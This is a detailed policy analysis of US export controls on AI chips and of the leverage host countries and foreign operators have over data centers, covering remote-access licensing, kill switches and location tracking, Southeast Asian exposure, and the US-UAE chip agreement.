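*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which also works out at 15,800 TPP per chip.

With cooling and other equipment, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt, or 1% of what the hypothetical site in the Carnegie model uses. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach the limit, and they would fill fewer than five racks. An operator also can't stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together if they share resources and balance their workloads.

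Until this rule, the United States controlled the sale of chips but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The bureau has now limited such rentals by attaching a condition to the chips. If a data center later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved or changed owner. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original purchase.

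Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos or products for each user, which may spare part of the business of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

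### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies, including Finland, Japan, South Korea and Britain according to JD Supra, could have bought chips with few limits. Countries under an arms embargo could have bought almost none. Every other country would have had a quota of 790 million TPP over a set period, which it could have doubled by making an agreement with the American government.

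These quotas would have affected host countries' leverage a good deal. A 100-megawatt site with 39,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has a TPP of about 1.5 billion, nearly twice the basic quota. Large American cloud companies could have applied for separate permission, but a local company that wanted to build such a site would have needed a deal with Washington first.

After complaints from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration took 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, companies weren't sure which older controls still applied, partly because the rule had moved some of them elsewhere in the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that companies asked whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, and the bureau replied that they did.

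### If a host seizes the chips

If Malaysia's government took 10,000 H100s from an American operator and gave them to a Malaysian cloud company, the handover would be an in-country transfer that requires a licence, because the new user is not American. The operator did not need a licence to import the chips because it is American. In Finland, the same transfer would not currently require a licence. The table compares the two countries for a local company with no Chinese parent.

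| What happens to the chips | In Malaysia | In Finland |
|---|---|---|
| An American operator imports them for its own use | No licence, but someone must report the shipment | No licence |
| The host gives them to a local company | Licence | No licence |
| That company rents out more than 760 of them to Chinese firms | Licence | Licence |
| That company sells them to a buyer in China | Licence | Licence |
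| The supplier sends that company new chips | Licence | No licence, unless Washington changes its lists |

A government that has just seized a data center is unlikely to apply for an American licence, but the requirement can still deter other businesses that the local company needs. American regulations forbid anyone to finance, store, use, move or service a controlled item while knowing that somebody has transferred it illegally. A maintenance company with American customers would take a big risk by repairing the Malaysian machines, and so would a bank that lent money against them.

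The US Bureau of Industry and Security has already shown that it believes it could stop routine chip maintenance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that when the bureau confirmed the controls on Chinese-headquartered firms in May 2026, it added that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips "until further notice". A local company holding seized chips could not expect the same assurance.

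Withholding spare chips would work slowly, because few chips fail each year. Ordinary pumps and power supplies usually don't need a licence. They would if the bureau put the company on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for almost anything covered by American export law. The bureau could also list a company in Finland, so Finland would probably not stay free of licence requirements for long after a seizure.

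The bigger loss for a country that seizes American chips is future shipments. For countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, the bureau lists possible penalties that include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. The bureau wrote the list to address smuggling and illegal rentals, but a government that openly confiscated chips could hardly expect milder treatment. The penalties could also extend beyond the company that received the chips and stop deliveries to every data center in the country, including ones that local companies had paid for.

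The rules make leaving easier for an American operator too, if it can get its machines past customs. It could ship them from Malaysia to its own data center in Thailand without a licence, provided the required reports were filed, while a Malaysian operator would need the bureau's permission to do the same. The home state can therefore help its own companies leave a host country while stopping the host's companies from moving their machines abroad.

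### What the rule does to Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian countries attracted data centers partly by doing business with both the United States and China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes them as offering a potential meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand. The November rule makes it much harder to do business with both.

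The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that 32% of the data center capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every tenant she could not identify were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. These figures measure business exposed to the controls, not business lost, since some tenants may get licences, use the exemption for recommender systems or stay below the threshold. However, she thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

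Much of the cost would fall inside the region. Specialist landlords own 84% of the region's data centers, although American cloud companies often build their own, and these landlords rely mainly on bank loans. Banks have arranged $48 billion of syndicated loans for these projects since 2023, and banks from the region provided 31% of the money, more than European or Chinese banks. Bridge and DayOne, two landlords tied to China mainly through ByteDance, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest landlords. If ByteDance leaves, its landlords lose rent, and a bank in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore may have a bad loan.

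The rule also changes which operators a host can believably threaten to evict. Such a threat is more believable when another operator wants the site, and in Malaysia the obvious candidate was ByteDance. ByteDance can still rent a building there, but filling it with American chips now requires a licence. American cloud companies can bring in chips without one, so they have become the hardest tenants to replace and the easiest to bring in if a host evicts a Chinese company.

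China loses too. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. If these figures are right, the region supplies around 15% of the computing power available to China, which gives Beijing a strong reason to bargain over the rule.

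### The threat to tax data centers abroad

Export licences control where chips go. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump went further and proposed to discourage American companies from building abroad, even in friendly countries. The first target was Finland, where Google had announced plans for large data centers in the north. On September 14, Trump wrote on social media that Google wanted to build there because it found American permits too hard to get. He said he was not happy and wanted the company to change its mind, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026).

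Finnish Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said he was not very worried and did not expect Google to withdraw (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). President Alexander Stubb told AFP that Google's investment would be good for relations with the United States.

On November 20, Trump told reporters that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries. He added that he had not yet told his own officials. He singled out the project in Finland and said his administration would not allow it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not say how large the tax would be, which companies would pay it or when it would start. By the next day, Finnish media were asking a professor what Trump's remarks meant for Google (Cedar News, 2026, *Professori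 arvioi*).

Trump would have trouble carrying out this threat. Only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to or try to use existing powers (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). The Democrats won control of Congress in November. The chip rules would not help him much either. They require no licence for Finland, and even if the Commerce Department added Finland to the list of five countries, Google would still be exempt as an American company. The government would have to rewrite the exemption or find another legal basis.

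Based on the Carnegie model's figures, a tax of about $350 million would cancel the advantage of a 100-megawatt site in the UAE over one in the United States. But if permits delayed the US site by a year, at a cost of about $550 million, a company might pay a substantial tax and build abroad anyway.

American communities have been making that delay more likely. Bragg reports that voters in 13 states decided 53 measures on data centers in 2026, and 52 of the results favoured limiting development. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls local opposition to permits a bottleneck. Trump advised these communities to "make them pay your community, but don't shut them off". A foreign host might try the same, but American towns are well placed to do it because the companies' other option, building abroad, might soon be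 heavily taxed.

Restricting construction abroad would also hurt American companies that have plenty of room at home. Ina Fried notes in Bragg's article that they often need foreign sites to keep services reliable, respond to users quickly and comply with laws that require data to stay in a particular country. Google can train a model in Texas for a customer in Helsinki, but it may not be able to store that customer's medical records in Texas.

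Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centers. A tax might make that more likely in some places. If Google left Finland, the country would still have land, electricity and customers, and a European company could build there with Nvidia chips without an American licence. The United States would still have sold the chips, but it would have lost an American operator, one of its better ways of enforcing its rules abroad. In countries that can't easily buy American chips, a Chinese operator would face one fewer competitor.

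The effect on host leverage would depend on how Congress wrote the law. A tax on new construction alone would weaken countries still trying to attract a data center, because operators would want better terms to offset the tax. It would strengthen countries that already had one, because an operator that lost its site could not replace it in a third country without paying the tax. A yearly tax on all foreign data centers would weaken both groups. An operator already thinking of leaving would have less reason to give in to a host's threat.

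### Whether Chinese chips are good enough

Losing American chips would matter less to a host if it could buy decent ones elsewhere, but at the moment it mostly can't. By Garcia Herrero's figures, two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, deliver only about 25% to 45% of the H100's performance. A host would need between 2.2 and four of them to replace each H100, or 22,000 to 40,000 to replace the 10,000 in the Malaysian example. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022, when measured by TPP, so each Chinese chip would deliver only about a tenth to a fifth of the B200's performance.

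Comparisons of single chips leave out software, networking and electricity use, which also affect a data center's usefulness. They also leave out supply, which may be the larger problem. China's AI chip designers compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. Chinese AI developers want more chips than they can get, so few are likely to be left for Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The November rule tightens supply further by making it harder for foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

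Whether Chinese chips are good enough depends on what the host wants to do with them. Slower chips can run hospital software or a published AI model, and a country with cheap electricity can install more of them. They would be a poor choice for a country that wants to rent computing power to the leading AI developers. So if a host can get enough Chinese chips, they may already protect its essential services from an American cut-off, but not yet its plans to be an AI hub.

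The controls also make captured chips more valuable while the alternatives are this poor. A seized H100 would be at least twice as fast as a new Ascend. A government that expected to lose access to American chips anyway would have little more to lose by keeping the ones it had. The threat of withholding chips deters seizure best when the host still expects to receive more, so it would be much weaker if the United States had already cut off supplies over another dispute.

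If better Chinese chips were available, a host could withstand an American embargo longer and threaten American operators more credibly. But it would still have to rebuild its software for different hardware, and it would become dependent on Beijing.

### Licences as something to trade

The American government has changed its policy on chip exports several times in two years. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules on selling certain chips to China itself. The bureau, which previously presumed it would refuse applications, now considers those for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, as long as an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips and the buyer has adequate security. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of each product to China may not exceed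 half the volume sold for use in the United States.

The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so for a time a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. This is hard to explain by security alone. If policy depends partly on what Washington and Beijing want from each other, a host country's access to chips can change for reasons unrelated to anything it has done.

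This may happen again soon. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The Treasury has also led trade talks with China. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10, 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks the future of the new controls depends on what they agree before then. China can bargain with its dominance of the supply of rare earths and other critical minerals.

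All this makes American retaliation look less permanent to a host considering a threat. A government that believes Washington will restore its licences within a year or two, in return for investment or help in a war, may decide it can wait. The UAE's experience partly supports that belief, since the United States lifted its restrictions there and got little visible in return. But the UAE was cooperating with Washington at the time, so its case is weak evidence of how the United States would treat a country that had cut the power to an American data center.

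Controls can also tighten quickly. The bureau announced the November rule on a Sunday and it took effect the following Thursday, too soon for an operator to pack even a hundred racks. Some members of Congress want to write several export controls into the annual defence bill, Wen reports. A president can relax a regulation as part of a trade deal but would need Congress to repeal a law, so a host that provoked those controls might wait much longer to regain access to chips.

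## What can be operated or switched off from abroad

Export licences determine which chips reach a host state, but they can't stop a machine that is already running there. The operator, its suppliers or the home state may be able to stop it from abroad. People often call any such power a "kill switch", but the term covers several different things. Companies can already close a customer's account, revoke the keys to encrypted data, and withhold updates and repairs. They can't disable the chip itself, which Nvidia says its products do not allow.

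| Remote power | Does it exist today? | Who holds it | What a host would be left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account or service | Yes, and companies have used it | The cloud company or AI developer | Working chips, but no cloud service |
| Revoking encryption keys | Yes | Whoever the contract gives the keys to | Working chips, and data and models that nobody there can read |
| Withholding updates and support | Yes | Suppliers of chips, servers and software | A working site that gets harder to repair and protect |
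| Disabling the chip | Only as a proposal, as far as anyone has shown | Potentially the supplier or the home state | Idle chips in a building with power |

### Closing an account

A cloud customer has no physical access to the machines it rents. It manages them by sending requests to the operator's control plane, software that checks the customer's account before carrying out each request. If the operator suspends the account, the control plane rejects further requests, and the operator can shut down whatever the customer was running. This can take minutes and doesn't require anyone to be in the data center.

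The operator's home state can order it to switch off a data center from abroad, and that state isn't always the United States. Richardson and colleagues found that 26 countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, while eight had Chinese operators but no American ones. AI developers can also switch off their models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it disabled two of its own for everyone.

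Several of the best-known withdrawals involve Microsoft. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Nayara's staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It said that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services before the end of July.

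So a supplier can cut off a large company in a country that never agreed to the sanctions. Microsoft's data centers in India did not protect Nayara. But Nayara lost office software, not computing power for AI, and its refinery kept running. Microsoft restored service quickly, which may mean that India had some leverage over a supplier with staff, offices and many customers there, though the lawsuit may not have been why Microsoft did so.

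The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it has acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that disconnected Khan. It is still disputed who made the decision. Either way, the loss of one official's email account is weak evidence about what would happen to a data center.

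In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. The data center kept running for its other customers. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out soon after the first reports appeared. A customer with enough warning can therefore leave before the operator cuts it off, much as an operator can leave before the host country acts.

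A supplier can also slow a service without ending it, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) mentions a current dispute over Starshield, SpaceX's satellite network for governments. SpaceX denies throttling Ukraine's service, but President Zelenskyy says curbs on it are hampering the country's drone defences.

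If a host seized a data center, it would have the chips but not necessarily a working cloud. How long the services lasted would depend on the product. Azure Local, a Microsoft system that customers run in their own buildings, has to contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones. Google sells a version of its cloud that needs no connection to Google. A ministry that bought such a system would lose much less if its account were closed, though it would still want updates.

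In April 2025 Microsoft tried to reassure European governments by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Nobody has yet had to run a global company's cloud from a backup copy, and doing so would be difficult.

### Revoking the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Data centers routinely store data encrypted and keep the keys in a separate system, which may be in another country. When a machine needs the data, it requests the key. If whoever controls the key has revoked it, the request fails, and anyone who takes the disks can't read the data on them. Some recent AI chips can also protect data while they work on it. Nvidia's H100, for example, encrypts what passes between it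 and the server's main processor and blocks outside access to its own memory.

The contract determines who holds the encryption keys. An AI developer that controls the keys to its model can rent machines in a country it doesn't fully trust, because a government that seized the machines should not be able to read the model. Likewise, if the host country's health ministry holds the keys to its patient records, the operator can't read them, although it could still delete them or cut off access to them.

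Revoking a key can be reversible. Amazon's key service lets a customer disable a key almost immediately and enable it again later. Deletion is permanent, so the service makes the customer wait at least seven days before a key is deleted. An operator in a dispute could therefore lock its data before negotiating. No operator appears to have done this to a host government.

A host without the keys to a developer's model could still use the chips to run a published one, provided it could operate the machines. The keys therefore protect the developer's model, which may be the most valuable thing on the site, but they do little to stop a government from using the computing power.

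### Withholding updates and repairs

An AI server depends on several layers of software, including firmware, which is stored on the device itself, and drivers, which let other programs use the chip. Suppliers issue updates to fix faults and security holes. If the updates stop, the server normally keeps working, and the effects build up slowly, as they do when spare chips are withheld. Security holes go unfixed, and some new AI models need newer software than the server has.

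Some machines depend on support far more than others. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the chip-printing machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion.

If the report is right, a supplier can build remote shutdown into very expensive equipment and still find buyers. That doesn't mean Nvidia could do the same to a data center. ASML has sold only a few hundred of its most advanced machines, and each needs regular attention from its engineers. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier examples holds about 39,000 chips, which mostly run without anyone touching them. Taiwan also has reason to welcome the switch, since it would stop an invader from using the machines, whereas a host government in a dispute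 with a data center's operator would be the target.

Congress is also treating repairs as a source of pressure. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing.

### Disabling the chip

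In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. The quoted claim included no technical details.

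Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that a switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

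This is Nvidia's word about its own products, and an outsider can't easily prove that a complicated chip has no hidden function. But Nvidia would lose a great deal if someone caught it lying, and nobody has publicly shown a remote shutdown of its AI chips. A host should probably assume that seized Nvidia chips would still start, but allow for some chance that they wouldn't.

Researchers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) suggests a secure module on each chip that would check for approved firmware and, in some cases, a valid operating licence. The same year, Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a chip that would need a new digital licence from time to time. They also described a "fixed set" design, in which chips could communicate quickly only within a small group. Such chips could run a small model but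 would be of little use for training a large one.

A supplier can disable a chip that runs on an expiring licence by declining to renew it. Unlike a remote off switch, this doesn't require a command to reach the chip. A government that seized the machines would know roughly how long it could use them before the licences expired.

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. Under that bill, advanced chips would need an operating licence, which would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

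### Finding a chip and stopping it

Locating a chip is much closer to being routine. A common method sends a message from a computer at a known place, called a landmark, and times the chip's reply. The speed of light in optical fibre limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after four milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the landmark, and several landmarks narrow the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait from Malaysia's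 data center hub in Johor.

Accounts differ on how ready tracking technology is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, points to working prototypes on H100s.

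On November 30, Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own. "Neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses data from the servers and the timing of their messages to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as two or three 100-megawatt sites would hold. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

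In its 2025 statement, Nvidia distinguished optional software under the user's control from a switch in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence no longer fits that description of software, because it is no longer optional for these customers. It monitors chips, but Nvidia has announced nothing that would let the software turn them off.

Location checks would also be nearly useless if a government seized a data center. They can catch smugglers who move chips to a forbidden place, but a government can seize a data center without moving any chips. Their location would still match the export licence even though the user had changed. Other signals might reveal that the operator had lost control, but the operator would very likely know that already.

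The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is mostly about smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a third bill on chip sales to China. The White House and the tech industry still opposed all three in August (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

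That opposition now seems less likely to stop the bill. According to Faisal, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach the three bills to the final defence bill, but they are not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. A Brookings researcher expects Trump would have to sign them as part of the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

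The details could still change. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a House version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether someone had illegally diverted an exported chip. Inspections, signed statements from a trusted company and location signals could all count. The requirement would apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so it would miss many chips already in place.

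Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The text does not ban such requirements, however. It orders later studies of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and allows the department to require stronger mechanisms afterwards. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a similar study in the Senate bill of "methods to modify the functionality" of chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reads an earlier draft as avoiding mandatory kill switches while postponing decisions on measures such as slowing chips down. Congress is close to requiring location checks or inspections but has postponed a decision about disabling chips.

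### What the host controls on site

A foreign operator can shut down a server in Johor from Seattle, but it can't keep the site running from there against the host's will. Replacing a broken pump, for example, takes local technicians, and the operator needs the host to let in foreign engineers and spare parts. The host can refuse visas, order staff to stop work, put police at the gate, or cut the power and the network cables.

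Local staff are less useful to a host that wants to run the site itself, because the operator can hire local technicians to look after the hardware and keep the engineers who understand the control plane in its home country. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the host gained leverage partly because local companies learned the foreign company's business. Remote operation slows that learning, so a country could host a data center for ten years without training many people who could run it alone.

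Cutting the network would block the operator's commands, but it would also cut the site off from its foreign users and from any keys or licences that come from abroad. So cutting the network, like cutting the power, is more useful for stopping others from using the site than for taking it over.

### Why an off switch doesn't stop a power cut

Capturing chips is valuable only if the host can use them. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, at the start of their fourth year, would be worth up to $360 million in future earnings. If each chip needed a licence that the supplier renewed every 90 days, a government that seized them just after a renewal could use them for 90 days. By the same figures, that use would be worth about $30 million, so the licence would remove more than nine tenths of the value of capturing the chips.

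If the government cuts the power when the work can't move and the chips can't leave, the owner still loses up to $360 million. An off switch in the chips doesn't reduce that loss, because the operator gains nothing by threatening to switch off machines that are already off. The formula for the owner's loss from denial therefore doesn't include whether the host can run the chips.

Remote control can still discourage a host from denying access to a data center by making denial more harmful to the host. If the host's ministries use the same company's cloud in another building, the company could suspend their accounts. That would be retaliation rather than protection, and it would also hurt the company. A company that cut off hospitals to win a dispute about electricity could lose the trust of customers in other countries. Its home state might be more willing to order the suspension, but would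 also have to deal with the diplomatic damage.

Protection against capture could even give hosts more to threaten. A developer that trusts its keys and licences may put its best models and newest chips in countries it would otherwise avoid, and would then have more to lose if the host cut the power.

If a local company owns the chips, an off switch would let the supplier or its home state threaten to cut off the host country's computing power. The US government could shut down a Saudi company's data center without entering Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi company would bear the loss. A host government might reasonably worry about this more than it hoped to gain from seizing American-owned chips.

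### Whether hosts would buy elsewhere

Nvidia has warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but some evidence supports it. After the accusations about the H20, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, although nobody had shown that it contained a switch. Beijing also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so mistrust was probably not the only reason. In the autumn of 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product.

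Replacing email is much easier than replacing AI chips. Huawei's chips are slower and in short supply, so most hosts would probably accept an off switch today if the alternative were no Nvidia chips. A Chinese supplier might also be able to cut off updates or build in an off switch. The objection gets stronger as the alternatives improve, and operators of the data centers that governments plan now will be buying chips well into the 2030s.

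A location check should drive away fewer buyers than an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects it to help American sales, because the US government could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. Without tracking, the group argues, the government must either tolerate smuggling or impose broad restrictions that send buyers to China. This is plausible for a host that only wants chips for its own use, but less convincing for a government that already suspects the United States of watching its data centers, since a location check would confirm part of that suspicion.

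Huizenga's amendment partly allows for the risk. It would have the Commerce Department compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and let it waive the security requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much. A host with a good second supplier might therefore get American chips with fewer controls.

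## What host governments have demanded, and when

Host governments were setting terms for foreign data centers well before the AI boom. Most of their recorded demands concern projects that companies had not yet built. Fewer concern operating sites, where Russia since 2022 is the main example of an open break between a host government and foreign companies.

### The UAE's bargain

The May 2025 agreement between the UAE and the United States is the largest known bargain over AI compute between a host state and a home state. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States would support a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a 5-gigawatt cluster, and the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The draft terms reported in a Reuters story in Malay Mail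 (2025) would have allowed the UAE 500,000 chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. A fifth of the chips would have gone to G42, and that share alone would have provided three or four times the computing power available to the UAE under the Biden administration's rules.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. The UAE can expect a return on the matching investment, but the investment also puts Emirati money under American jurisdiction, so Washington could freeze Emirati stakes in data centers in Texas if the UAE shut down American data centers in Abu Dhabi.

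In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) writes that G42 reportedly owns and pays for the campus, while American companies are expected to run the AI models, software and cloud services. An earlier contract between Microsoft and G42 had firmer safeguards, including financial penalties and arbitration in London. Chavez found no equivalent safeguards for the new campus as of October 2025.

Delivery has been slow on both sides. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, enough for about 100 megawatts according to Just Security. That is 7% of one year's quota in the draft terms. The *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, from May 2025, set out plans for 200 megawatts in 2026, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* later raised this to 500. By early December 2026, engineers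 were still testing the first 200 megawatts, housed in two buildings that could hold about 70,000 chips. The campus therefore does not yet have room for a full year's quota.

The war with Iran may slow the project further. Iran's armed forces named the campus as a target, and Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning it as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule (Stan 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Spreading the sites out would protect them from missiles, but the UAE would still control the power supply to all of them.

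### What the upgrade of July 2026 gave the UAE

In July 2026, the United States lifted chip restrictions on the UAE, but only for listed buyers. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive AI chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned corporations, still need a licence.

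G42's place on the list also lapses on April 6, 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise, and if G42 has not become an American company by then, it must apply again. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised to make it one, "mostly owned by U.S. investors". The UAE would then give up majority ownership of its leading AI company, and both the campus's owner and its main tenants would be subject to American law.

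| Promise | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (draft terms) | United States | 35,000 approved for G42 in November 2025; listed buyers have needed no licence since July 2026 |
| A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | UAE, with American partners | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished and in testing |
| American data centers at least as large as the Emirati ones | UAE | Promise repeated in July 2026 |
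| G42 to become an American company | UAE, reportedly | Deadline of April 6, 2027, after which G42 must apply again |

As written, the rule allows chips to change hands inside the UAE without an American licence if every new user is on the list, which includes Emirati government agencies. A ministry that seized Microsoft's chips for its own use would therefore apparently not need a licence, although a Malaysian company that received seized chips would. Washington could quickly remove the ministries from the list, but until it did, it would need another legal ground for punishing companies that serviced the machines.

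Hosting data centers was probably not the main reason for the upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including in the operation against Iran. Saudi Arabia also had large plans for American chips, and its AI company Humain got an approval of the same size in November 2025, but the country did not get the upgrade. The UAE's larger plans and more detailed investment promises could explain some of the difference. But the UAE also hosts American aircraft at Al Dhafra Air Base, beside the planned campus, and the base may have helped it get access to chips more than the campus has.

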